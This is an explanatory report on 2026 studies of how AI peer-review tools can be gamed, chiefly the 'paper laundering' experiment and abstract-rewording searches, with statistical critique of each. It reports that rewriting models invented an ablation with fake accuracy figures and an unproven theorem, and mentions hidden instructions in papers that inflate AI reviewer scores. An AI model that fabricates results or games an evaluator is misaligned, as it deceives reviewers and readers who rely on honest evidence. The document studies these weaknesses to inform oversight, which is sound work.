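# How easily AI peer-review tools are fooled: the July 2026 study and the evidence around it

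## The July 2026 report and how AI tools review papers

AI peer-review tools read a scientific paper and write an assessment of it, work that journals and conferences have traditionally given to other scientists. Most use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, as the reviewer. This AI reviewer receives the paper with reviewing instructions and returns a written review, usually with a score. On 8 July 2026 the magazine Science News reported, in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, that AI peer review does not produce diverse feedback and that authors can trick it into giving higher scores. Science Buddies (2026), an education site, listed the article with a summary stating that peer review is in crisis and that AI might offer a solution but has problems of its own.

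The study behind the article is a position paper, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), by Joachim Baumann, Jiaxin Pei, Sanmi Koyejo and Dirk Hovy of Stanford University and Bocconi University. The researchers argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They had an LLM rewrite 60 papers without adding any new science, and the papers' AI review scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10. They also found that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. According to ThePrint's *AI reviewers make it easier to get research published* (2026), the researchers presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul on the day the Science News article came out. Four people had reviewed the paper for ICML under a policy that forbids reviewers from using LLMs at all. The researchers also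 included AI reviews of their own paper in an appendix.

### How peer review works

In peer review, independent experts judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The most sought-after venues in AI research are conferences, which review papers once a year on a fixed schedule. One of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so much of the research on AI reviewing uses its data.

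For its 2027 edition, ICLR asked authors for an abstract by 18 September 2026 and the full paper a week later. After a deadline like this, reviewers bid on papers by marking the ones they would like to read. The organisers then assign the papers, and each reviewer checks the assignment for conflicts of interest and topics outside their expertise. The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, give this order, and other large AI conferences work in much the same way. At least three people review each NeurIPS paper, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Each writes a review and gives the paper an overall rating, the review score. The authors then reply, and reviewers may change their scores.

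An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and discussion rather than averaging the scores, then recommends acceptance or rejection. In ICLR's 2026 round, someone exploited a security flaw and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, and reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR (2026) reset all scores to what they were before the authors' replies, froze the discussion and brought in new area chairs, who had to work out how each discussion would probably have ended. The organisers later found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years.

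The program chairs of ICLR also think peer review is mainly for helping researchers find the work that deserves attention, since nobody can read everything. It also pushes authors to improve their papers, gives outsiders some reason to trust a result, and guides institutions that hand out jobs and grants. The chairs say a reviewer judges correctness and significance separately. In their view, correctness is mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work, while significance is a matter of taste, and shared taste partly defines a research community.

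### Too many papers, too few reviewers

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and accepted 5,355 of them, or 27.4%. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The NeurIPS 2025 fact sheet lists 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, so there were about eleven papers for each area chair to decide on. ICML 2026 had more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to Dudík (2026) in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

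The latest figure comes from a social-media post by Hiemstra (2026), who put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, about three times the previous year's number. The post included a screenshot of another researcher's remark that this was more than in all earlier years combined. ICLR had by then limited each author to 20 papers and each team of newcomers to one.

Reviewers are scarce because it takes years to become one. The ICLR chairs point out that in a field of stable size, the supply of experts would eventually match the supply of papers, but machine learning has far more newcomers than experts. About 20% of the submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee, so those papers took up reviewing time without contributing any reviewers. Much of the growth came before capable AI tools. The tools have since made it easy to produce something that looks like a paper, even for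 people who cannot check its claims.

Other parts of science are under the same pressure. The Insider reported that arXiv, where many researchers post papers before any review, received 40,363 manuscripts in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and now limits authors to two a month. Cohen reported in *AI is flooding peer review* that submissions to the management journal Organization Science rose 42% after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The journal's editors found that the extra papers were not better on average. In Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*, Roy Perlis, who edits the medical journal JAMA+AI, said that reviewers have become harder to recruit since the pandemic. The article also cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, in which roughly half of about 1,600 scientists said they had used AI to help with peer review.

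AI reviewers are competing with a human review system that was already unreliable as well as overworked. Baumann and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS in which roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers.

### How an AI reviewer works

Baumann and colleagues used a simple AI reviewer, a model given the paper as a PDF and a set of standing instructions. The team took the instructions from Agents4Science 2025, a conference that used AI reviewers, and adjusted them to ICLR's guidelines. They instructed the model to act as an ICLR reviewer with very high standards and to consider the paper's technical quality, clarity, significance, originality, ethics, limitations, and use of earlier research, as well as whether others could reproduce the work.

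The instructions also require the model to answer in a set format: a short summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors and, last, a rating from 1.0 to 10.0. A 4 means the paper is just below the acceptance threshold, a 6 means it is just above, and a 10 means the conference should showcase the work. A gain of half a point therefore matters most to a paper already near the threshold.

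In this design the model has only the paper to work from, without the raw data or any way to rerun the experiments. Human reviewers seldom rerun experiments either, but they can draw on their own experience of which results tend to hold up, and that experience varies between reviewers. The model has to distinguish a strong result from a strongly worded claim about a weak one using only the text.

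The team ran its reviewer on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. These are general-purpose models, not specialised products for vetting papers, although the Science News headline might suggest otherwise. The experiment cannot show whether a purpose-built system would do better or worse.

Scores also vary from run to run, because an LLM's word choice is partly random. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reported on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of the papers. Any change in score excludes a paper from that figure, so most of the drift may be small. Still, a higher score for one rewritten paper is weak evidence that the rewriting raised it, so an experiment on manipulation needs to average scores over many papers.

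### Other jobs for AI in peer review

Baumann and colleagues tested only AI reviewers that write the whole review and set the score. In 2026, AAAI, a general AI conference, provided reviews written entirely by an LLM alongside the human reviews, but the LLM reviews contained only comments, with no score or recommendation to accept or reject. Conferences also use AI for narrower tasks, and the study's results do not directly apply to those.

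One such job is to comment on reviews written by humans. ICLR used AI this way in 2025, in a study of more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received the comments revised their reviews. The human reviewer still reads the paper and chooses the score, so an author trying to exploit the tool's weaknesses could affect the score only by way of the reviewer.

Screening happens before or alongside review. For 2026, ICLR ran software on every submission to detect machine-written text and told area chairs which papers had a lot of it. Another system looked up each paper's references in bibliographic databases and on the web to find works that do not exist. It raised many false alarms, such as for foreign titles that authors had translated into English, so at least three people checked any flagged paper before the conference rejected it. Checking references suits software better than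 judging papers does, because a person can quickly confirm the result and rewording a paper cannot make an invented source real. Human reviewers do poorly at it. The Decoder reported that GPTZero, a detection company, found at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it had an interest in the result, but readers can look up the citations themselves.

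Other tools advise authors. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, offered ICLR authors a week of free automated feedback before the September deadline. Reviewers and area chairs never see this feedback, so an author gains nothing directly by gaming the tool. Such advice can still affect a later AI review, because the rewriting experiment worked by giving an LLM the paper and an AI review of it.

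### What it means to fool a reviewer

An author fools an AI reviewer by getting a better verdict without improving the science. Missing an error is a different failure, because it can happen even when the author is honest. Researchers test for it by planting a known flaw in a paper and checking whether the review mentions it. Writing a poor review is also different, because a review can be vague or focus on trivial points and still end in a fair score. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which former journal editors preferred the AI review to the human one in 87% of the pairs they judged. A reviewer that good might still score a paper higher just because its wording changed.

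This definition is hard to apply because the AI reviewer's instructions include clarity among the criteria, and a rewrite can make a paper clearer. When it does, some rise in the score is consistent with those instructions. A difference between two scores is therefore not enough to show that the reviewer was fooled. One also has to show that the rise is larger than the gain in clarity deserves, or that it comes from something else, such as more confident adjectives or claims that the data do not support.

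### Two conditions for automation

Baumann and colleagues set two conditions for any automated reviewing system. First, the system must not collapse the range of expert opinion that peer review brings together. Several reviewers are worth having because they notice different things. Second, raising a paper's score without improving its scientific content must not be trivially easy.

The word "trivially" matters because human reviewers can also be manipulated, so requiring complete immunity would rule out everyone. Neither condition states a threshold, so people can agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether a system passes.

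The authors consider both conditions necessary but not sufficient, even together. If a system met them, it would still be unclear who answers for a bad decision, how to check that automation had improved the results, and how much human oversight a conference should give up for speed. The authors object to automating judgements that affect acceptance before anyone has properly evaluated the tools. They do not want to ban AI from peer review, and they treat help for human reviewers as a separate matter.

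### Three measures

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two group averages in units of the typical spread within the groups:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If two sets of scores differ by 1 point on average and the typical spread is 2 points, d is 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. When values lie close together, a difference of a few per cent can produce a large d, so it helps to know both the percentage difference and d.

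AUC measures how well scores separate accepted papers from rejected ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the conference's decisions may be wrong, a high AUC shows agreement with those decisions but not necessarily good judgement of the science.

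Embedding similarity measures how alike two texts are. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. Baumann and colleagues compared the lists by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between them. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The measure doesn't separate what a review argues from how it is phrased. Two reviews can use the same stock phrases but make different criticisms, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge, or make the same criticism in very different words.

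## Rewriting 60 papers to raise their AI review scores

Baumann and colleagues tested whether an author can raise an AI review score without improving the science. They drew 60 papers at random from ICLR 2026, and the AI reviewer reviewed and scored each one. A second LLM, the rewriting model, then received the review and the paper's LaTeX source, the code most AI researchers use to typeset their papers. It rewrote the whole main text in one pass. The team compiled the new version into a PDF and gave it to the AI reviewer for a second score. They call this procedure paper laundering.

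Nobody corrected the rewrites along the way. One rewrite cost about $0.25, so a full set of 60 cost about $15.

The rewriting model had to respond to the criticisms in the review, keep the existing figures, tables and citations, and stay close to the original length. The appendices stayed unchanged. The model could add references, but it had no data or code and could not run experiments. Reviewers of machine-learning papers often ask for more experiments, and the model could answer such a request honestly only by stating that those experiments were missing.

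The team repeated the procedure under 24 conditions, combining four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Three sets of instructions were close paraphrases of one another, and the fourth also told the model to phrase the paper to sway an AI reviewer. Every condition used the same 60 papers, which gave 1,440 before-and-after comparisons. This is a good test of whether the result depends on a particular instruction or model, but a weaker test of whether it holds for other kinds of paper. The sample was also not entirely random, because the team took the LaTeX source from arXiv and so could not include papers that hadn't been posted there.

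### The size of the gain

Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points across all 24 conditions, less than a quarter of the distance from a 4, just below the acceptance threshold, to a 6, just above it. The team checked each condition with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size to determine whether the rises outweigh the falls by more than chance would explain. In nearly every condition, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

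GPT-5.4 was the better rewriter, whichever model did the reviewing and whichever instructions it had. An earlier draft of the study is consistent with this. According to an AI review of that draft, which Baumann and colleagues print in their appendix, GPT-5.1 was the only rewriting model, the mean gain was just 0.28 points, and scores rose for between 42% and 48% of the papers and fell for very few. The gain therefore depends a good deal on the rewriting model, and an author today could use a stronger one than either of those in the experiment.

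Scores from the two GPT reviewers tended to rise more than Claude's. The researchers connect this with evidence that LLMs favour their own text. That may be right, but both rewriting models came from OpenAI. Without rewrites by Claude, the researchers cannot rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores change less whichever model does the rewriting.

### Whether chance could explain it

AI review scores vary from run to run even when the paper stays the same, and Baumann and colleagues do not report reviewing the unchanged papers a second time. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a similar experiment on wording, measured how much each reviewing model's scores varied for identical papers. Without such a measurement for the laundering experiment, any estimate of this noise has to start from an assumption.

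Suppose a single score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two scores of the same unchanged paper then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 points, so a rise of 0.45 in one paper could easily be noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 8% of unchanged papers, or roughly five in 60, would gain a full point or more when scored again.

An average over 60 papers is much steadier. Its standard error from this noise is 0.7 / √60, or about 0.09 points, and the reported gain is five times that. Even if a single score had a standard deviation of 1.25, the gain would be about twice the standard error in a single condition. It also matters that the papers were a random sample. If the team had picked papers with low first scores, some of those scores would have been low by bad luck and would have risen on a second reading, with or without a rewrite.

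In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which an AI reviewer accepted papers with an average score of at least 6, and an LLM revised the rejected ones using their AI reviews. The average score of the 35 human-written papers in the first round of revision rose from 5.66 to 6.02. That gain of 0.36 is similar to the gain from laundering, but every paper was in the round because it had scored low, so part of the rise may be recovery from an unlucky first score.

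The average gain in the laundering experiment is very probably real, since nearly every condition also passed the Wilcoxon test. But a second review of the unchanged papers would have shown how many of the individual rises were luck. If the originals had first gone through the same conversion from source to PDF, that review would also have shown whether formatting affected the scores.

### What the rewrites changed

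For each paper, the team listed the words that the rewrite had added and the words that it had removed, then sorted some of them into four categories. Hedging words express caution ("may", "suggests") and emphasis words express strength or importance ("robust", "crucial"). The averages per paper were:

| Category | Added | Removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 52.4 | 29.4 | +23.0 |
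| Emphasis words | 33.5 | 23.0 | +10.5 |
| Transition words | 43.9 | 47.1 | −3.2 |
| Common academic filler | 218.9 | 223.7 | −4.8 |

Baumann and colleagues report a 78% increase in hedging words, but that figure compares the number added with the number removed, not a paper's totals before and after rewriting. Rewriting a typical paper added 52.4 hedging words and removed 29.4, for a net gain of about 23. The study doesn't give the totals, so readers can't calculate the percentage increase from it.

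The counts show that the rewrites changed the tone, but they do not explain the higher scores. More emphasis might impress a reviewer, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that AI reviewers reward confident wording. But the rewrites added, on net, twice as many hedges as emphatic words, which should have lowered the scores. One possible reason it did not is that the AI reviewer was instructed to reward authors for being open about limitations. If so, some of the reward for hedging was legitimate. Separating these effects would require changing one kind of wording at a time.

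The researchers also read both versions of five papers, chosen at random from those that had gained at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic. The abstracts were worded more confidently, the introductions had longer lists of contributions, and the conclusions presented the results as more relevant.

Other changes went further by adding new material. The rewriting model made up an entire ablation for one paper, including accuracy figures for several parameter settings. An ablation is an experiment that varies or removes one part of a method to see how much it matters. Another paper had a new section answering hypothetical reviewer questions with generic explanations. A third had a new theorem with no proof behind it in the original. One rewrite added a section on societal impact to a paper about making undetectable deepfakes, and the researchers concede that adding it was not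 a bad idea.

The researchers inspected only five papers and chose them from those whose scores rose most, which makes the results harder to interpret. If scores are as noisy as assumed above, chance alone would raise the scores of a few of the 60 papers by a point. The researchers did not inspect papers whose scores stayed level or fell. If those papers contain invented results just as often, the inventions may have had little to do with the gains.

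The AI review of the earlier draft already cites the same percentages for hedging and emphasis, and the same kinds of invented material. GPT-5.1 was the only rewriting model at that stage, so the analysis of the text must describe GPT-5.1's rewrites. How GPT-5.4 changed the papers to achieve its larger gains remains unknown.

### Style and invention

Baumann and colleagues define paper laundering as cosmetic rewriting, and in their abstract they attribute the gains to "stylistic changes rather than scientific results". That is only partly accurate, because the changes included an invented ablation with a table of made-up accuracy figures. An AI reviewer that gives credit for those figures is accepting false evidence, which is a different weakness from being influenced by style. Human reviewers working from the same PDF are probably also vulnerable to false evidence.

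The researchers' conclusion that AI scores rise too easily without better science still holds, because fabricating an experiment doesn't improve the science. But the fabrications do affect what the study shows about AI reviewers in particular. If much of the 0.45-point increase came from fabrications, the result mostly shows the limits of judging a paper from its text, and replacing the AI reviewer with a person might help less than expected.

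The researchers claim that laundering breaks no rules, because conferences allow authors to use AI for their writing and an author could launder a paper and say so openly. That is true of rewording but not of fabricated results. Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers warn that laundering exposes authors to accusations of misconduct, because conference guidelines make them responsible for everything in the paper, including what an AI wrote. A careful author would read the rewrite and delete whatever was untrue. The experiment does not measure how much of the gain in score would remain after that, which is what such an author would most need to know.

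The laundering instructions told the model to preserve every table and figure, but nothing prevented it from adding new material beside them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, built a revision system that proposes small local edits and blocks any edit to a results table. Even so, they say they cannot guarantee that no technical detail changed.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) also object that paper laundering, as an unrestricted rewrite, mixes changes to scientific content with changes to presentation. They kept methods, data, equations and results fixed and let a system revise the presentation over several rounds. Scores still rose by an average of 1.21 points, so presentation alone can raise AI scores by more than the 0.45 points gained in the laundering experiment, at least with repeated attempts. This makes it more likely that style also accounts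 for a fair part of the laundering gain, but the two procedures differ too much for this result to prove it.

### Rewritten papers grow more alike

Baumann and colleagues also looked at how scientific writing would change if laundering became common. They computed embeddings of each paper's abstract and introduction and measured how similar the papers were to one another before and after the rewrite. The average similarity rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529, and they report a Cohen's d of 1.02, a large effect. They warn of an "intellectual monoculture" in which everyone writes in the style that the AI reviewer prefers.

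The study reports 6,903 pairs from 60 papers, but a set of n texts makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 60 papers make only 1,770 (60 × 59 / 2). It would take 118 texts to make 6,903 pairs (118 × 117 / 2). The researchers do not explain the discrepancy. They may have rewritten each paper twice, once in response to each of the two AI reviewers in the earlier draft, and lost two of the 120 results, but this is a guess.

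The significance test has a related flaw. The study reports a t value (the average change divided by its standard error) of 84.8, which is almost exactly 1.02 × √6,903, the value that results from treating every pair as a separate observation. But the pairs overlap, with each of the 118 texts belonging to 117 pairs, so one odd rewrite shifts 117 comparisons. The effective sample size is closer to 60 papers than to 6,903 pairs.

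A correction would make the t value much smaller, but the finding would remain. For averages over pairs, the worst case with 60 independent papers is a t value of about 1.02 × √(60/2), or 5.6, which chance would very rarely produce. The match between the numbers also suggests that this d compares the average change with the spread of the changes rather than the spread of similarity between papers. If so, "large" means that most pairs moved closer together, even if only slightly. The shift itself is only 0.032.

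The subjects of the papers stayed the same, so the convergence must come mainly from wording and structure, but it may have nothing to do with AI reviewers. An author who asks an LLM to polish a paper, without trying to please an AI reviewer, may end up with the same style. Li and colleagues had an LLM polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content, and most of the linguistic features they measured, such as length and variety of vocabulary, shifted towards those of papers written entirely by an LLM. Many authors already polish their papers this way, so some of the convergence that Baumann and colleagues fear may be happening without any automated reviewing. Baumann and colleagues also used only one company's models for their rewrites, and authors using a mixture of models might converge less.

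### The objection that rewriting improves papers

Some people will say laundering is harmless because it makes papers better. Clarity is one of the AI reviewer's criteria, and a rewrite that also answers a reviewer's questions, states the limitations and cites the missing literature improves the paper on several others.

Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can help authors with readability and grammar. They say laundering, as they define it, is different because it rewrites papers to suit the AI reviewer's preferences, with no human oversight and no new experiments to support the changes. They add that authors who submit such text risk committing plagiarism and misconduct without knowing it, and that papers as a whole would become more uniform even if each one became clearer.

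The point about experiments is sound, since rewording cannot supply missing evidence. The other arguments do not fully answer the objection. Laundering is risky for authors, but that does not show that the higher scores were undeserved. The definition also excludes human oversight, so it leaves out what is probably the most common case, an author who lets a model rewrite the paper, reads the result and fixes the worst problems. The argument about uniformity concerns the literature as a whole, so it would also count against an honest reviewer's preference for clear writing if all authors used the same tool to make their writing clearer.

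The most direct way to answer the objection would be a blind comparison, in which experts rate the original and rewritten versions without knowing which is which. Baumann and colleagues report no such comparison. The AI review of their earlier draft lists this omission among the paper's weaknesses and adds that a few of the changes may have been beneficial.

The closest available evidence, from Zhao and colleagues, supports the objectors, because it suggests that optimising a paper for an AI score can also make knowledgeable readers like it better. Their system revised papers to raise an AI-assigned score designed to predict citations. Researchers and engineers who had or were pursuing a machine-learning doctorate compared 364 pairs of original and revised papers blind, with three people judging each pair. In 287 pairs (79%), at least two judges preferred the revision, and in 174 of those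 all three did.

That figure may not apply to the laundered papers, because Zhao and colleagues' software protected the results tables. The judges said which paper seemed of higher quality, and a judge might well prefer a paper with an extra ablation without knowing that the ablation was never run. Any future blind rating of laundered papers would also need someone to check each new claim against the original paper.

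Li and colleagues ran a narrower check on 22 papers written by an LLM. For each problem named in the AI review, people compared the relevant paragraphs before and after revision. They set aside 56 problems that no change to the text could have solved. Of the remaining 174, the revision had improved on 81, or 47%. But the LLM had predicted the experimental results in these papers instead of obtaining them, so the check measures improvements in the presentation of made-up results.

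A second missing comparison is a neutral rewrite, in which a model tidies the prose without seeing a review or aiming for a score. If that raised scores by just as much, the gains would come from ordinary polishing rather than from optimising for the reviewer. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, the average score rose by 0.25, from 5.69 to 5.94, after an LLM had polished 40% of the text. They used a different reviewing model, so their figure can't be subtracted from the 0.45 gain, but it suggests that plain polishing could account for a good share of it. Yang and colleagues, however, report that polishing does not explain their own, much larger gain. Both results could hold if polishing raises scores a little and responding to a reviewer's complaints raises them more.

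Separate scores for each criterion would also have helped, but the AI reviewer in the laundering experiment gave only an overall rating. The reviewer that Macharla Vasu and colleagues used also scores soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. If only the clarity score had risen, that would have supported the objectors. A higher evidence score would have been hard to defend, since the paper contained no new evidence.

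An AI system can also raise scores honestly. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave their system the code of 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected and the others borderline acceptances, and let it run new experiments over up to five rounds of revision. AI review scores rose steadily, and a separate AI reviewer that had not guided the revisions also gave the later versions higher scores. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. Each revision run took about nine hours on a large graphics processor. An AI reviewer that has only the PDF cannot easily distinguish an ablation that took hours of computing from one that a rewriting model fabricated for 25 cents. This seems a more serious problem than AI reviewers giving higher scores for emphatic adjectives.

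### Which papers a gain of 0.45 points would help

Suppose, as an invented example, that a conference lets an AI reviewer decide alone and accepts every paper that scores at least 6. Ten papers score 4.2, 4.8, 5.1, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 5.8, 5.9, 6.3 and 7.0, so the conference would accept two. If every score rose by the average gain of 0.45 points, the papers at 5.6, 5.8 and 5.9 would also be accepted, for a total of five. The paper at 5.5 would reach 5.95 and still be rejected. A gain of this size changes the outcome only for papers that start between 5.55 and 6.

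If the AI score is one of four equally weighted scores and the three human scores stay the same, a 0.45-point rise in the AI score raises the average by about 0.11 points. If the ten scores are averages of this kind, only the paper at 5.9 would get in.

Real conferences have limited space, so a fixed threshold would not last long under an AI reviewer. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the original papers average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, so a cut-off of 6 would admit far more than the roughly one in four that ICLR accepts. Suppose instead that the invented conference accepts the four papers with the highest scores: 5.8, 5.9, 6.3 and 7.0. If only the 5.6 paper's author launders it, its score rises to 6.05 and it replaces the 5.8 paper, whose author did nothing wrong. If all ten authors launder their papers and gain the same amount, the original four are still accepted. In practice some papers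 gain more than others, so the ranking would partly reflect how much rewriting raises each paper's score.

Baumann and colleagues state that laundering raises a paper's chance of acceptance, but the published version doesn't give the size of the increase. According to the AI review in the appendix, the earlier draft gave an estimate of 7.3 percentage points for a score gain of 0.28. That estimate used data from ICLR 2025, where people made the decisions, so it assumes that a point from an AI reviewer would affect acceptance as much as a point from a human reviewer.

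## Other experiments that changed only the wording

In the laundering experiment, the rewriting model sometimes invented results, so the experiment cannot show how much wording alone changes an AI review score. Other teams have run more tightly controlled experiments that change only the abstract, or only the presentation, and are meant to leave the evidence unchanged.

Experiments that change only a paper's wording go back at least to 2025, when researchers borrowed standard tricks for misleading text classifiers, such as swapping words for synonyms. Yang and colleagues say that work showed that surface changes can inflate AI review scores but did not explain why. In the 2026 experiments, an LLM writes fluent alternative wordings, and most of the experiments use the AI reviewer's own scores to choose which to keep. None of these experiments hide instructions to the AI reviewer inside a paper,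 a trick that most conferences ban. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* that hidden instructions still raise many scores but work far better on some model families than on others.

### Rewording the abstract alone

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstracts of papers in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*. The team, led from the University of Oxford, used 80 rejected conference papers, 40 written by people for ICLR 2025 and 40 written by AI systems for Agents4Science 2025. They also used 20 medical papers accepted by the journal Nature Communications. The AI reviewer received the extracted text of each paper without its appendices, and the abstract made up about 3.5% of that text in a conference paper.

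An LLM reworded each abstract in three styles. In the meaning-preserving style, it rephrased the abstract and discarded versions it judged to differ in meaning. In the rewriting style, it wrote a new abstract using a summary of the whole paper. The overclaiming style was meant to exaggerate the paper's contribution, but the instructions in the appendix also include a warning against exaggeration, so these abstracts may overclaim less than the name suggests.

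For each style, the team searched for a better-scoring abstract over five rounds. In each round, the LLM wrote four new versions (eight in one setting), and the AI reviewer scored the paper six times with each version. If the version with the highest average beat the current abstract, it became the starting point for the next round. Most searches therefore tried 20 abstracts, which took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

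The team then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight reviews of the reworded one. It used two models, GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each as both writer and reviewer. The rewording met the looser of two success criteria if the average score rose. To meet the stricter one, the rise also had to pass a Wilcoxon rank-sum test at the 5% level, which checks whether the reworded paper's scores tend to rank above the original's. Using eight reviews of each version accounts for run-to-run variation much better than the single before-and-after pair in the laundering experiment. These reviews also seem to be separate from the ones that guided the search. That matters because an abstract that beats 19 others probably got some of its winning score by luck, which wouldn't carry over to new reviews.

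With the best of the three styles for each paper, the average score rose for more than 60% of the conference papers, and significantly for about 38%. The significant gains averaged 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Rewriting was the most effective style on both models. In one example, a new abstract with the same meaning raised a paper's score from 3, a rejection, to 6, just above the acceptance threshold, and the review listed fewer weaknesses.

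### How much of the success is chance

The gains of 1.31 and 0.88 exclude every paper on which the rewording failed. If scores for the other 62% did not change on average, the gain across all 80 papers would be about 0.50 points for Gemini (0.38 × 1.31) and 0.33 for GPT. These are close to the 0.45-point gain from laundering, which rewrote the whole main text once, though the models differ and the Oxford-led team used a search.

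The significance test also raises the published average gains, because papers with small but real gains mostly fail it and are left out. With eight reviews on each side, a gain must be at least about 0.8 times the typical spread between reviews of the same paper to pass (1.645 × √(1/8 + 1/8), using the bell-curve cut-off for a one-sided 5% test).

Li, Zhang and colleagues do not say how they picked the best of the three styles, which affects how often a useless rewording would pass by chance. If they chose the style from its scores during the search and then tested only that one, a useless rewording would pass 5% of the time. If they tested all three and counted a paper as a success when any of them passed, the false success rate would be up to 14% for three independent tries (1 − 0.95³), but roughly 12% here because the tries share the same eight reviews of the original.

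Even 14% is well below 38%. Suppose 14% of the papers unaffected by rewording pass, and all of the affected papers pass. For 38% of all papers to pass, rewording must then affect at least 28% of them, since (38 − 14) / (100 − 14) = 0.28. The stricter result therefore holds even under the least favourable reading, though a sample of only 80 papers leaves some uncertainty.

The looser result, a rate of just over 60%, is not evidence that rewording had an effect if the team counted a success whenever at least one reworded version beat the original. If rewording had no effect, the averages for the original and the three reworded versions would be four draws from the same pool. The original would be highest only a quarter of the time, so at least one reworded version would beat it for 75% of the papers, minus some ties.

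The team also tested the reworded abstracts on AI reviewers that had not been used in the search. They tried larger models from the same two companies, models from the rival company, and two other sets of review instructions, one with almost no guidance and one with a lot. Success rates generally fell, while the gain among successes stayed about the same size. The researchers present the steady gain as a sign that the effect carries over, but the drop in the success rate is a better guide. Only large rises counted as successes, so the gain among them would be large however few there were. Still, some abstracts succeeded on unfamiliar reviewers, which shows that an author need not know which model a conference uses.

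### Rejected papers and journal papers

Scores were easiest to raise for papers that the AI reviewer had first rejected. More than 50% of these papers rose significantly, by at least 1.25 points on average, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers, which gained about 0.75 points. If the team tested all three styles, chance could account for roughly half of the significant rises among borderline papers. The weaker effect on borderline papers makes the practical threat somewhat smaller, because a modest rise matters most for them.

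The rewriting and meaning-preserving styles changed the scores of human-written papers more easily than those of AI-written ones. The researchers suggest that AI-written papers may already be written in a way that AI reviewers rate highly. But one of the four groups in that comparison had only about 12 results, so the difference could easily change with more papers.

For the Nature Communications papers, the team used only the rewriting style, which removes the best-of-three problem. Rewriting succeeded on four of the 20 papers with Gemini (20%) and one with GPT (5%). At a 5% threshold, a useless rewording would produce one success in 20 on average, the same as the GPT result. Four or more successes would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the Gemini effect is probably real. The four papers gained 0.66 points on average, but four are too few to say how large the effect is.

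The researchers think the results for the journal papers changed less because those papers are longer, so the abstract makes up only about 1.5% of the text. That is plausible, but the papers also came from a different field, had already passed human review, and were reviewed under instructions based on the much stricter standards of the journal Nature. Any of those differences could matter as much as length.

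More computing power seems to help. For one paper on which the normal search with Gemini had failed, the team ran 50 rounds instead of five and took more reviews of each abstract, at about 17 times the cost. The score rose by about one point, on top of an earlier half-point gain. The researchers infer that well-funded authors would have an advantage. That is a reasonable inference, but it rests on a single paper.

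### Higher marks for soundness

Unlike the reviewer in the laundering experiment, this one also scored soundness, presentation and contribution separately, from 1 to 4. In the successful cases, the soundness and contribution scores both rose more than the presentation score.

The rise in soundness scores is hard to defend as a reward for clarity, because soundness covers the methods and evidence, which had not changed. However, these averages cover only papers whose overall rating had gone up, and an LLM that gives a paper a higher overall rating may raise its other scores too. That would explain why soundness rose, but not why it rose more than presentation.

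Li, Zhang and colleagues offer a second argument against clarity as the explanation. They used a small language model to measure how predictable each abstract was, treated predictable text as fluent, and report that abstracts in the rewriting style were slightly less fluent than the originals. But their formula, as printed, gives the most predictable text the lowest fluency score, so either the formula contains an error or the abstracts in the rewriting style were actually more predictable. Predictability is also a poor measure of whether a scientist would find an abstract clear.

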